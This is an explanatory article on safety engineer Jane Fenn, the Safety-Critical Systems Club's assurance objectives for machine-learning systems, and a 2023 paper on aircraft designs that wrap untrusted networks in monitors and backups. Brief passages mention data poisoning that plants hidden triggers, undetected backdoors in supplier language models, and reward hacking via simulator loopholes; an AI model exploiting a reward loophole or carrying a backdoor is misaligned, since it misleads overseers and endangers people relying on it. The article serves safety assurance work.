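# Jane Fenn and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance on assuring autonomous systems

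## Fenn, the club and the record of her contributions

Jane Fenn is a safety engineer at BAE Systems, the British defence and aerospace company. By 2023 she had worked in the field for more than 30 years. She is active in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based professional network for people who build, study and regulate systems whose failure can kill or injure. The club publishes guidance on how to show that such systems are safe, including systems that use machine learning. Fenn is one of many contributors to that guidance. She has also co-written papers for the club's annual symposium and sat on the club's steering group.

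### The club and its working groups

The club first met in 1991, when IEC 61508, now a standard reference for the safety of electronic systems, did not yet exist. Its newsletter published this history in the anniversary issue that also carried *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable* (2022), an essay by the safety researcher John McDermid. In the early years the Centre for Software Reliability at Newcastle University ran the club by telephone, post and email. Today it is a not-for-profit organisation whose participants include engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators. After the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty software led to the prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, the club extended its scope to any computer-based system or service that could cause harm.

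The Safety-Critical Systems Club holds a symposium every February, with invited talks, submitted papers and a printed volume of proceedings. The 34th, in York in 2026, had AI and autonomy as one of its themes. The next will be in Bristol on 9–11 February 2027.

Much of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's work between symposia happens in working groups, which share industry practice, write guidance and try to influence standards. There were ten in early 2022. A 2025 issue of the club's newsletter, *Safety Systems*, described thirteen, on subjects from multi-core processors to safety culture.

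One of these is the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), which Philippa Ryan leads. In 2018 it published a document on the safety challenges of autonomous systems, followed by the Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems, in editions of 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. The heading on its web page now calls it the *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, but the text below still uses the older name, as did the February 2025 newsletter. Neither gives a date or reason for the change. The new name is easy to confuse with that of the Safe AI Working Group, a separate body that Alan Simpson leads and that began work at the 2024 symposium. The two groups planned to work closely together, since autonomous systems make heavy use of AI.

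### Safety cases, and why learned behaviour strains them

In its guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) describes an assurance case as a claim about a property of a system, together with the arguments and evidence that support the claim. The claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and many regulators require one. Assurance means both the justified confidence that an assurance case aims to give and the work of producing it.

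For software that applies a train's brakes when the train passes a red signal, the specification defines when the brakes must come on. An engineer can find the code that implements the requirement, test it on both sides of the threshold and put the results into the safety case. A reviewer who doubts the claim can trace it back from the test to the code to the sentence in the specification.

A component that finds pedestrians in camera images, one of the examples in the 2022 guidance, leaves no such trail because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian. Developers instead collect images, and a training procedure uses some of them, the training data, to adjust a neural network until its outputs match the answers the developers want. They then test the network on other images, the test data. People outside the development team may use verification data for an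 independent check, although the guidance allows this set to overlap with the others.

The specification may still require a component that detects pedestrians, but an engineer cannot work out from that requirement how the network will treat a new image, because the network learns its behaviour from examples. A safety case therefore has to give reasons to believe that the examples resemble what the system will meet in use, and that good results on them will carry over. If every training image shows a dry street in summer, a high test score on more summer images is no evidence that the network will detect pedestrians in snow.

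Some systems learn without a fixed data set. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives rewards that depend on what it did and the state it was in. The safety engineer then has to ask whether the environment was realistic and whether the reward described the right behaviour, and can't determine either from a set of labelled pictures.

At a club seminar in October 2021, McDermid noted that machine-learning components, such as those that recognise objects on the road, typically perform at ninety-something per cent, whereas safety engineers would hope for an error rate of ten to the minus something. A classifier that is right 99% of the time is wrong on one input in a hundred, whereas a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ means one failure in a million. The comparison is loose because accuracy counts single inputs, safety targets often count hours of operation,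 and a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames. But the gap is wide enough to explain why designers look for protection outside the learned component, the subject of the paper that Fenn and three colleagues gave in 2023.

In his 2022 essay, McDermid made the related point that developers of complex systems cannot assume they have dealt with every uncertainty by the first day of service. They should aim for a system that is safe enough to deploy, then manage it throughout its life and learn from unintended consequences as they appear. On that view, developers cannot set the safety case aside once the system enters service. Fenn's 2025 paper concerns safety cases for systems in operation.

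### Fenn's roles

Fenn was on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Steering Group by February 2022 and was still a member in May 2023. In February 2025, the club listed her as one of the group's eighteen current members, along with two of her co-authors, Mark Nicholson and Yvonne Oakshott.

She also co-chairs the Safe System Architecting Working Group with Siyuan Ji, whose contact address is at Loughborough University. The club and INCOSE UK, a systems engineering organisation, jointly set up the group in 2024. A system's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the connections between them. The group studies which safety concerns should drive the choice of architecture, and which architectural choices make safety easier or harder to achieve. It meets online every six weeks, and it wants architectural models to supply material for the safety case directly, rather than have safety treated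 as one more view of a finished design. In June 2026 the group's page on the club's website still listed Fenn as co-chair with a BAE Systems address, which is the most recent public evidence of both her employer and her role in the group.

Her interest in architecture predates the group. In their slides for *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) described themselves as members of SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, a joint standards committee for AI in aviation, and connected the talk with the committee's responsibility for guidance on suitable system architectures. The committee was then drafting AS6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI. Fenn therefore took part in formal standards work as well as the club's voluntary guidance, although her committee membership does not show which parts of a draft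 she wrote.

### The record by date

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's online catalogue has few entries from before 2012, so it may be missing earlier work by Fenn. The contributions described below date from 2019 onwards and are taken from the catalogue and the contributor lists in the guidance.

| Date | Work | Fenn's part |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Safety Assurance Objectives, SCSC-153 | Not among the contributors |
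| January 2020 | Safety Assurance Objectives, SCSC-153A | Named contributor |
| February 2020 | "Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)" | Co-author with Ran Wei, Richard Hawkins and Yvonne Oakshott |
| January 2022 | Safety Assurance Objectives, SCSC-153B | Named contributor |
| October 2022 | "How Do I Get Into Safety" (newsletter) | Co-author with Paul Hampton, Roger Rivett, Dewi Daniels and Sean White |
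| February 2023 | "Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems" | Co-author with Ganesh Pai, Mark Nicholson and Michael Wilkinson |
| May 2023 | "60 Secs with … Jane Fenn" (newsletter) | Interviewee, and sole name in the catalogue |
| February 2024 | Safety Assurance Objectives, version 4 | Catalogue credits the group only |
| February 2025 | "Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases" | Co-author with Mark Nicholson and Richard Hawkins |

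Of the three symposium papers, Hawkins co-wrote those from 2020 and 2025, and Nicholson co-wrote those from 2023 and 2025. The title of the 2025 paper echoes "A New Approach to creating Clear Safety Arguments", which Hawkins published in 2010 with John Knight, Patrick Graydon and Tim Kelly. Only the 2023 paper has autonomy in its title. The other two are about safety cases, and their relevance to machine learning depends on how far methods for building and maintaining them apply to learned components.

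Fenn is not named in the February 2026 symposium programme, but this is weak evidence that she has stopped contributing. The catalogue also has no symposium paper of hers for 2021, 2022 or 2024, and in the 2026 programme the Safety-Critical Systems Club described the Safe System Architecting group as having been active. The catalogue, whose latest entries date from May 2026, does not yet include the group's own guidance.

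The catalogue record for the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) lists the working group as author and gives no individual names, so it does not show whether Fenn contributed.

Three other club documents matter to anyone writing a safety case for a system that learns. The Data Safety Guidance covers harm from faulty data. The Assurance Case Guidance covers how to construct, review and maintain the case, and the Goal Structuring Notation standard defines a notation for drawing its arguments as diagrams. The catalogue lists all three under the names of working groups, so it does not publicly link Fenn to any of them. She may have commented on a draft, as a club member easily could, but there is no basis for crediting her with their content.

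### What a contributor list can show

Fenn's inclusion in the 2020 and 2022 contributor lists is evidence that she helped prepare those editions, but the lists do not show which passages she wrote, if any. Contributors to a document of this kind may draft text, comment on drafts or argue a point in a meeting, and the lists do not distinguish between these kinds of work. According to the documents, people contributed as individuals and need not agree with everything in them. Neither edition matches objectives to authors, and the change history gives "The SASWG Team" as the author of every version.

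The recommendations in the 2020 and 2022 editions are not those of Fenn's employer, BAE Systems, either. According to the notice at the front of the 2020 edition, the views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect those of their employers or of the club (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2020). The 2022 edition has the same notice.

Fenn may have joined the group to write the architecture part of the guidance, but the dates do not establish that she did. She is absent from the 2019 list and present in the 2020 one, and in 2020 the group first filled in two large parts of the guidance, on system architecture and on the behaviour of the whole platform. Her later paper and her working group both deal with architecture. But a newcomer in 2020 could have worked on either of the new parts, on the older material or on the whole text.

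The papers are a more reliable record of Fenn's contributions, because she signed them with a few named colleagues and readers can fairly attribute the argument to each author. But the order of names is a poor guide to who led the work. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's catalogue generally lists authors alphabetically by first name for multi-author symposium papers from 2020 and 2023, so "Jane" comes before "Ran", "Richard" and "Yvonne" whoever did the most work. For the 2023 paper, the catalogue lists Ganesh Pai first, while the title slide of the talk begins with Fenn and Wilkinson.

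The catalogue lists only one item under Fenn's name alone, *60 Secs with … Jane Fenn* (Fenn, 2023), a newsletter feature of quick-fire questions "on system safety and life". The technical proposals that bear her name are all joint work.

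## What the club's guidance asks of machine-learning systems, 2019 to 2026

The Safety Assurance Objectives, which name Fenn as a contributor in 2020 and 2022, list outcomes that developers of an autonomous system should be able to show they have achieved. The working group wrote them mainly for systems that use machine learning, which it expected to be common and the hardest to assure. It left out staff competence, the law and general safety engineering because it assumed developers already have standards and management systems for those. It also chose not to define "autonomous", because people can usually recognise an autonomous system and learn little from long debates about the definition.

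The 2022 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance contains 44 objectives, each with a code, a discussion of how it relates to safety and some example methods. Developers may use other methods, and may rearrange the objectives to suit a different development process, but should provide evidence that the system meets the objectives.

The group sorted the objectives into three levels and divided each level into viewpoints, which it calls projections.

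| Level | Concern | Viewpoints (number of objectives) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Preventing faults in the learned component and in the software and hardware that run it | Experience (4), task (7), algorithm (4), software (2), hardware (2) |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerating faults once the component is part of a larger system | Tolerance (5), information provision (4), adaptation (2) |
| Platform | What the whole system should and should not do | Behavioural specification (5), interacting items (3), people (4), environment (2) |

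The viewpoints overlap, and the group used them mainly to help think of objectives. Users do not need to spend long deciding whether lane markings, for example, belong to the environment or to the interacting items.

One of the document's two illustrations is a medical application that classifies images as benign or malignant. The computation level is the classification itself. The architecture level includes integrity checks on each image and several classifiers. The platform level is the complete application, which may include the scanner, the patient records and the network between them. The document later mentions this application only in passing.

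### The classifier

COM1-1 reads "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately." For the medical classifier, that means recording where the scans came from and protecting the collection from accidental or unauthorised changes. A developer who obtains scans from outside should also check them for poisoning, in which an attacker plants a few crafted samples that give the network a hidden trigger. Labels also need attention because labellers can disagree. The group's example is a person walking beside a bicycle, whom one labeller may call a pedestrian and another a cyclist. Two radiologists can likewise disagree about a lesion.

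COM1-3 reads "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." The training images take the place of a written specification, so the developer has to argue that they suit the task. The suggested methods begin with simple statistics: plotting each feature, looking at typical samples and outliers, and reviewing the results with people who know the field. A radiologist, for instance, might notice that the images include no cases of a rare tumour.

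Test scores can mislead too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test images show a malignant tumour. A classifier that labels every image benign is 95% accurate but misses every cancer. The group warns about such unbalanced data under COM2-3, which covers measuring performance objectively. It also recommends using an entirely independent data set for at least some of the measurement, despite the cost, because networks learn shortcuts. A network might learn to recognise the scanner at a cancer hospital and score well until another hospital uses the network.

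COM2-5 reads "The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage." For conventional software, coverage can mean the share of statements or branches that the tests execute. A neural network performs the same calculation whatever the input, so this measure is of little use. The group suggests covering the range of inputs instead, for example by testing combinations of weather, road type and traffic for a car. It also suggests measuring which combinations of artificial neurons the tests activate, but concedes that this is not equivalent to the older measures. An easier option is to test the opposite of the requirement, using images that the classifier should definitely reject.

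The group also wants the algorithm's behaviour to be explainable (COM3-3), but it points out that explanations can change the data the system receives. For example, if doctors learn that the word "unusual" in their notes triggers a particular decision from a diagnosis system, they may start to write differently. The notes would then no longer resemble the ones the system learned from.

### Living with wrong answers

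Because learned components make far more errors than traditional safety-critical software, ARC1-5 requires the architecture to tolerate incorrect outputs. In one suggested design, conventional software checks each output and reruns the computation if the output looks wrong. Another combines the votes of several different computations. A third pairs the learned component with a simpler conventional channel and a safety switch, much like the design Fenn and colleagues proposed for aircraft in 2023. The medical application could combine its classifiers' votes, but classifiers trained on the same scans may all miss the same tumour.

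ARC1-2 reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The system has to detect inputs that its development data do not support and respond safely. The simplest detector stores the lowest and highest value of every feature in those data and rejects anything outside the resulting box. But the box may contain large regions with no samples, and an input just outside it may be ordinary. Other detectors estimate the distance to the nearest known sample, or use several networks trained from different starting points to estimate uncertainty.

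This check differs from watching for distribution shift (COM1-4), which usually means a change in the overall pattern of inputs. A developer may make half the training scans malignant so that the network is trained on enough of them, although most scans in the clinic are benign. The proportions then differ by design, but each new scan may still resemble the training scans.

The group had good reason to make its methods for responding to a strange input optional, because their safety depends on the application. The methods include reusing the last good input and replacing the strange input with the closest familiar one. Either might do for a temperature sensor that fails for a moment. Both would be dangerous in the medical application, because the last good scan belongs to another patient and the closest familiar scan may show a healthy person. It would be better to declare the computation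 invalid, which the group also allows, and send the scan to a radiologist unclassified.

The adaptation objectives cover changes to the system after it enters service, whether through updates or continued learning. ARC3-1 reads, "Inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur." The group suggests choosing a set of situations, setting a minimum performance for each, and releasing an update only if it meets every minimum. This catches updates that make common cases worse, but problems in rare cases are harder to detect. A new version of the classifier may do better on common tumours and worse on one that rarely appears in the test images, and the developer then has to argue that the trade-off is acceptable.

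ARC3-2 concerns behaviour before, during and after the change. A system with two copies of the architecture can keep one working while the other updates, but a system with only one may have to stop, so a car might accept updates only when it is parked and empty. If an update fails, the system usually goes back to the last good version. This does not help if the old version has the serious flaw that the update was supposed to fix, so the group wants every system to have a safe state in which it can remain for a considerable time.

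### The whole application

PLT1-2 reads "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." The group recommends looking for hazards in what the whole platform does, such as a car stopping too late, rather than in what one component does, such as the brakes coming on too late. In the medical case, the corresponding hazard is a patient going without treatment. The definition also has to include the safe state, which can be hard to specify. For example, a stationary car is safe in many places but not on a level crossing.

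This definition involves all three levels. The classifier's required performance is decided at the system level, so the developer must first decide how many missed cancers the whole application can tolerate. COM2-3 then provides the classifier's measured miss rate, and if that rate is too high, the architecture has to compensate.

Some platform objectives may lead a developer to use less machine learning, or to rely less on people. Under PLT1-1, developers must justify each use of autonomy-enabling techniques, and the group sees a strong safety argument for traditional methods wherever they are adequate. PLT3-1 requires the safety-related demands on people to be reasonable, so it would be hard to defend an application that depends on a tired radiologist to spot one wrong result among hundreds of correct ones.

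The developer also cannot assume that a person who overrides the system is misusing it. In its discussion of misuse (PLT1-4), the group cites an accident in which conventional software blocked an aircraft's thrust reversers even though the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway and people died.

PLT4-2 covers awareness of the environment. For the document's medical application, the environment could include the type of scanner, the time of the scan, and the patient's identifier and current medication. A correct classification filed under the wrong patient would still cause harm, and no test of the classifier would detect the error.

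### How the editions changed

The first edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019) contained a small set of objectives, all at the computation level. In 2020 the club added the architecture and platform levels and moved adaptation from the computation level to the architecture level. It also reworded the objectives as outcomes, so "data should be acquired" became "data is acquired".

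By 2022, experience from applying the objectives to a number of unnamed projects had led the group to clarify PLT1-2 and delete PLT1-3, whose intent other objectives already covered. The group also extended its discussion of fourteen objectives to include new research, and added material on reinforcement learning. ARC1-2 had referred to "training, test and verification data", which assumed a fixed data set, so the group changed the wording to suit reinforcement learning as well.

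Under COM2-3 the group warned of reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit a loophole that earns reward without the intended behaviour. If the loophole is a flaw in the simulator, a second, separately built simulator might expose it, though at considerable expense. The group admitted that the relationship between adaptation and systems that keep learning in use was still "somewhat opaque".

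Version 4 followed in February 2024. In its catalogue entry, the Safety-Critical Systems Club describes the purpose, readership and scope in almost the same words as in 2022 and lists no changes to individual objectives. The group has moved the comparisons with other guidance that appeared in earlier editions to a supporting document, the club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024). It will not update these comparisons because it now has confidence in the content of the objectives, but it still reviews new standards informally.

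There is no public sign of a fifth version. In May 2026 the Safety-Critical Systems Club still presented version 3 on the group's web page, so anyone citing an objective by its code from that link should check the wording against version 4.

### Objections and uptake

The objectives repeatedly use words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" without defining them. The group argues that guidance for every industry cannot fix one meaning, so users must explain and justify their own. This is reasonable, but two developers could offer very different evidence for COM2-5, and the approach relies on a reviewer who can tell whether either is enough. The group conceded in 2022 that it was often unclear how best to satisfy an objective, or how to demonstrate that a system satisfies it.

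The 2020 edition also did not distinguish trivial systems from ones that could kill. Two years later the group added advice on tailoring, which means matching effort to a component's criticality. Its worked example uses two grades, "Basic" and "Very High". For COM2-5, Basic requires tests that cover the inputs expected in operation. Very High also requires tests that cover failures, adversarial inputs and the algorithm's internal features, as well as formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For conventional software, the grades correspond to Levels D and A of the aviation standard DO-178C.

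The 2022 edition only partly answers the objection. Every objective still applies at the lower grade. In 2020 developers could argue that an objective did not apply to them, but in 2022 they could argue only for treating it superficially. The illustration covers only the computation level, and the group put it in an appendix because they had less confidence in it than in the objectives.

The lack of a track record is more serious. In 2020 nobody had applied the objectives across an entire autonomous system. In 2022, after the unnamed projects, the Safety-Critical Systems Club still did not judge the objectives "proven through use" and said they rested more on theory than on practice. The main support for the objectives was the set of comparisons, including one with the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI, which revealed no significant shortcomings once the group had set aside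 ethics, employment and other subjects outside its scope. Such comparisons can show that the objectives have few gaps, but neither they nor the confidence the group expressed in 2024 is evidence that systems built to the objectives have fewer accidents.

Outside the club, the University of York recommends the 2022 edition as complementary reading in SACE, its guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments. The recommendation is evidence that specialists take the objectives seriously, but it does not show that any project has used them. York is also not wholly independent of the guidance, since its repository lists the 2020 edition (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020) as a York publication.

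The guidance is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The 2022 examples are mostly components with a narrow task, such as classifying images or planning routes. Under COM1-1, the group warned that a developer who cannot adequately define the source of the data will find it difficult to make a convincing argument. A company that builds on a supplier's large language model will often be in that position. The group accepts pre-trained models, but it wants their use explicitly justified and doubts that ordinary testing would find a hidden backdoor. Such a company would have to rely heavily on the architecture around the model and on strict limits to what the platform may do.

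### The separate guidance on data

A different working group maintains the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance*. Version 4.0 appeared in February 2026 in three volumes, on requirements, practical methods and background. The guidance covers any data that could contribute to harm, such as the layout of railway signals or charts of underwater obstructions.

The analyst first describes the system and its use, then lists its data artefacts, the items or collections of data that the system generates, processes or consumes. The guidance gives a table of 24 data properties, including completeness, accuracy, timeliness and traceability. A hazard typically arises when data lose one of these properties, so the analyst links each risk to an artefact and a property. The next step is to set safety requirements and a data safety assurance level, which indicates how rigorously the developer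 should demonstrate the properties. The developer then treats the risks, verifies that the data meet the requirements, and reviews the work whenever the system, the data or their use changes.

One property, "Goldilocks", means having neither too much data nor too little. The group added it after real incidents, and describes a failed transmitter that filled a shared data link with random noise. The error checks were meant for occasional faults, so with this much noise several false messages passed as valid every second.

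The first volume covers training data only briefly. The group names bias, poisoning and omission as problems even in curated data sets, and cites the data used to train a tumour detector as an example of data on which people's safety depends. Explainability is the ability to explain the purpose and effect of data to those who need to understand them, and the group considers it particularly important for systems that learn. The second volume has chapters on AI and machine learning, and the group plans further work on both, including large language models.

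For the medical classifier, the method would treat the training scans as one artefact. A loss of completeness could mean that a rare tumour is missing, a loss of integrity could mean that some labels are wrong, and a loss of timeliness could mean that the scans come from machines the hospital has since replaced. This gives a developer a more concrete way to approach COM1-1 and COM1-3 than the word "appropriately" does. However, the 2022 Objectives refer to the Data Safety Guidance when discussing maps and other information from outside the platform, but not in the objectives on training data.

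## Aircraft designs that contain untrusted machine learning, 2023

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, a paper for the club's February 2023 symposium, Fenn and three colleagues examined whether familiar aircraft design patterns can make a system safe when one of its elements is machine-learned. A design pattern is a reusable arrangement of parts, such as a main computer with a backup. Working from basic principles rather than experiments, they considered each pattern with a neural network in it and worked out which of the pattern's assumptions still held.

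### Development assurance levels

Civil aviation sets two kinds of safety requirement for a function, a maximum failure rate per hour of operation and a Development Assurance Level (DAL), which runs from A for the most critical functions to E for the least. The DAL determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function and how much evidence they must produce. It addresses design mistakes, which failure rates describe badly. Engineers can measure the rate at which a bearing wears out, but a wrong line of code gives the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

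Developing to level A is expensive, so engineers try to limit how much of a system needs it. Under ARP4754A, the main guidance on developing aircraft systems, they can split a function between independent parts and develop one to level A and another only to level C. Several of the patterns in the paper put the neural network in the level C part.

How a component fails also matters. It may produce nothing (loss of function) or something wrong (erroneous function), and loss is usually easier to notice. For example, if a neural network finds the runway in camera images and guides an aircraft down to it, the crew would notice a blank output at once, but might not notice one that puts the runway fifty metres too far left.

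### Single channels, monitors and backups

In the simplest design, a single channel, the network must meet the landing function's full safety requirement, so if landing is DAL A, the network is too. Fenn and colleagues thought this might be acceptable for functions with minimal safety requirements, but probably not for more critical ones. Engineers had no accepted way to determine how often a neural network fails or to show that its developers had been rigorous enough. A 2020 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean claimed to determine such failure rates, but the public version omitted the method.

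An active monitor is a separate component that checks the network's output and can disconnect the network or mark its output invalid. It protects against wrong outputs but not against lost ones, since disconnecting the network leaves the aircraft without its guidance. A typical allocation gives DAL A to the monitor and DAL C to the complex function, the paper's term for the part built with AI or machine learning.

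That allocation makes sense when the monitor is simple. For conventional software, checking that the inputs are within range may be enough. But every pixel of a runway image can be within range while the network misreads the scene, and the network may work well at noon but badly in low sun. The monitor then has to recognise the conditions in which the network is unreliable, and each extra check makes the monitor harder to verify.

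A backup protects against loss of function. In a conventional aircraft, the main function can have DAL A and the backup DAL C. If the main function uses machine learning, these levels could be reversed. However, the main function still has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and signal the backup, and the authors knew of little evidence that learned components can do this. Designers also have to decide how good the backup must be. A basic "limp home" capability might be acceptable if it takes over once a year, but not on every cloudy approach.

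Industry usually combines the two patterns, using a monitor to determine when to switch to a conventionally developed backup. The monitor and backup get DAL A, and the complex function gets DAL C. This removes the need for self-diagnosis only if the monitor contains enough information about how the network turns inputs into outputs to detect when the network will go wrong.

The monitor could check the network's outputs instead, but engineers would then have to define a safe output without reference to the camera images, and a wrong runway position can look plausible. Engineers could also give the monitor its own sensors, such as one that measures visibility, so that it can detect when the aircraft has left the network's operating domain. This helps only with conditions engineers already know are bad for the network.

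Switching can itself create a hazard, because a backup rarely gives exactly the same guidance as the function it replaces. Where and when control passes between them may therefore be a safety requirement. But developers may learn where the network performs badly only while building it, under the less rigorous DAL C process, and the DAL A monitor then depends on those findings. The design also assumes that the monitor costs much less to develop and assure than the function it watches. Fenn and colleagues doubted that this would be easy to achieve with machine learning.

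### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is the general form of this combination. Trusted monitors check the complex function's inputs, outputs or execution. If they detect a threat to safety, a switch passes control to a trusted alternative. The monitors, switch and alternative form a wrapper around the complex function. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces that architecture to work by Lui Sha in 2001.

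Designers first have to decide where the untrusted part ends. Machine-learning software usually processes images before they reach the network, and it makes some of the same checks as a monitor. A DAL A monitor can't share this code if it is only DAL C, and raising the shared code to DAL A gives up part of the saving. One solution is to put the critical input checks in a separate, highly assured step and leave routine processing inside the untrusted part.

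If the wrapper has to meet DAL A, current aviation processes set three conditions for assuring the complex function only to DAL C:

1. Developers assure the complex function to DAL C or higher, and take credit for the reduction only once in the whole design.
2. The wrapper correctly detects every failure condition of the complex function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the complex function can cause the monitor to fail.

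Fenn and colleagues thought engineers could probably protect the monitor from the complex function's failures by isolating the two. They were unsure whether anyone could achieve DAL C for a learned component or detect all its failures.

The doubt about DAL C has weakened since 2023. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that fitted learned components into conventional assurance processes up to DAL C for a few applications, including runway sign classification.

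The doubt about detection is harder to remove. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, so they raise the same questions as the network. Checking whether an input lies inside the operating domain requires a complete definition of that domain, which is difficult to write for a system that interprets images. Some failures also involve inputs that look ordinary, and nobody can write a specification for a monitor that catches unforeseen kinds of failure.

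Some illustrative figures, which are not from the paper, show how reliable the monitor must be. If the complex function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, dangerous failures get past it at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in a million hours. To meet a target of once in a billion hours, roughly what regulators expect for catastrophic failures in large airliners, the monitor could miss no more than 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ of the failures, or 1 in 100,000.

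Such a miss rate would be very hard to demonstrate by testing. For 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 300,000 representative failures without a single miss. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that is three billion hours of flying. Simulation would be faster, but the simulated failures would have to resemble real ones. A monitor that misses 1% of failures in clear weather may miss far more in fog, when the network may also fail most often. The calculation also assumes that the backup always works. Still, a monitor that misses 1% of failures makes the function a hundred times safer, and would be good enough for a target of one failure in 100,000 hours.

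### The case for runtime assurance

Fenn and colleagues considered the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation compelling. They cited Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter aircraft and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. In their talk, they also gave the example of integrity checks in satellite-navigation receivers, and noted that a 2021 standard from ASTM International recommends runtime assurance for untrusted complex functions.

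These successes may not carry over to a network that interprets images. A ground-collision monitor can compare the aircraft's path with a terrain map, regardless of why the pilot is flying towards a hill. But a monitor for the runway network has to locate the runway, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve. Runtime assurance is therefore most convincing where engineers can define danger without solving the same problem as the complex function.

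Jha, Rushby and Shankar made a related objection in 2020, arguing that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitors, so monitors with separate, weaker sensors are a poor choice. In their alternative, model-centred assurance, the monitors use the same input channels as the main system to build a model of the environment. This gives the monitors better information, but a blinded camera could mislead both them and the main system. Fenn and colleagues left the design for later work because it did not fit the patterns they were studying.

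Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, later addressed the same weakness in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. They let monitors use the outputs of the learned components, which designers of runtime assurance normally forbid, and derived formal conditions under which the system remains safe. Their work suggests that strict separation between monitor and network is not always necessary, but developers would have to prove that the conditions hold in their own system.

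According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), monitoring methods come from separate research communities, and each covers only part of the risk. The paper includes an experiment on vision-based landing.

### Changing the output

Two of the newer patterns come from research on self-driving cars. In value overriding, the system replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe one. For example, a network might estimate the friction between a car's tyres and the road, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the car uses a worst-case friction value instead. In an adaptive version, the threshold depends on how risky the situation is, so the car can accept a less certain estimate when the risk seems low.

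Fenn and colleagues objected that accepting more uncertainty in exchange for performance conflicts with the fail-safe design that airworthiness rules require. Fail-safe design includes keeping margins for adverse conditions that nobody has defined or could foresee. If the system reduces its margin whenever the situation looks safe, developers must show that every reduced margin is safe under all foreseeable conditions. Small reductions across aircraft, airports and air traffic control can also add up and make the whole operation riskier than the one the regulator approved. The objection applies most directly to the adaptive version, because a fixed threshold with a true worst-case value gives up less margin.

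Even the fixed version depends on the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. A network can be confident and wrong, especially on inputs unlike its training data. *GURU* notes, in discussing earlier research, that uncertainty estimates get worse on such inputs, which is when an independent check is most necessary. The adaptive version also needs to know how risky the situation is, and finding that out may require the perception that the pattern is supposed to make safe.

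Function modification corrects the network's output instead of replacing it. A network that detects objects draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. The box may cover only part of an object, such as the left half of a vehicle. In 2022, Schuster and colleagues proposed that a conventional program should enlarge every box by a factor based on how well the boxes matched the real objects in training. They measured the match by dividing the area that the predicted and correct boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They proved how much enlargement is enough for the box to contain the whole object, given any overlap above zero seen in training.

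The proof does not cover objects that the network never detects, because there is no box to enlarge. Missing an object is the more dangerous error for collision avoidance. Enlargement also can't correct a false alarm, which might make an aircraft manoeuvre unnecessarily or add to the pilot's workload. The paper therefore concluded that function modification needs to be combined with other patterns, such as a second detection channel with different sensors or a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

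### Dividing the inputs

In input partitioning and selection, different channels handle different inputs, and at least one channel contains no machine learning. The paper's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice can be stored in a very large lookup table, which gives the manoeuvre to make for each combination of values such as distance and heading. In a design from 2021, neural networks reproduce most of the table in much less memory. A small table, called a safety net, gives the advice for inputs on which the networks are known to perform poorly.

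Fenn and colleagues pointed out that this does not reduce the assurance required. Only one channel provides the answer for any given input, so every channel, along with the logic that chooses between them, must meet the full requirement. At a higher level, the design is a single channel. The conventional channel must also be correct and could in principle do the whole job, so the network needs some other justification. In ACAS Xu, the network is used because it saves memory and power.

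Christensen and colleagues have since measured that saving on simplified, open-source versions of the system. Their networks gave the right answer for at least 97% of the table entries, and a small table corrected the rest. Together, the networks and correction table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones, small enough for current aircraft computers. Christensen and colleagues compared the networks with every entry, so they could guarantee the correct output at every point on the table's grid. This guarantee is narrower than the earlier design's check, which covered continuous regions between grid points.

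This is stronger evidence than a sample of test cases, and it resolves part of the concern about assuring the network. But it works only because a complete table of correct answers exists, and there is no such table for camera images. Agreement with a table also does not show that the table is right.

### The proposed catalogue

The authors concluded that established aircraft patterns remain valid in principle, but that engineers will have to adapt them to the ways learned components fail. They found that some newer patterns, in their current form, are unsuitable for highly critical functions. They recommended a catalogue of patterns and combinations for systems that contain untrusted technology, a method for judging whether a pattern suits a system, and reusable safety arguments for each pattern.

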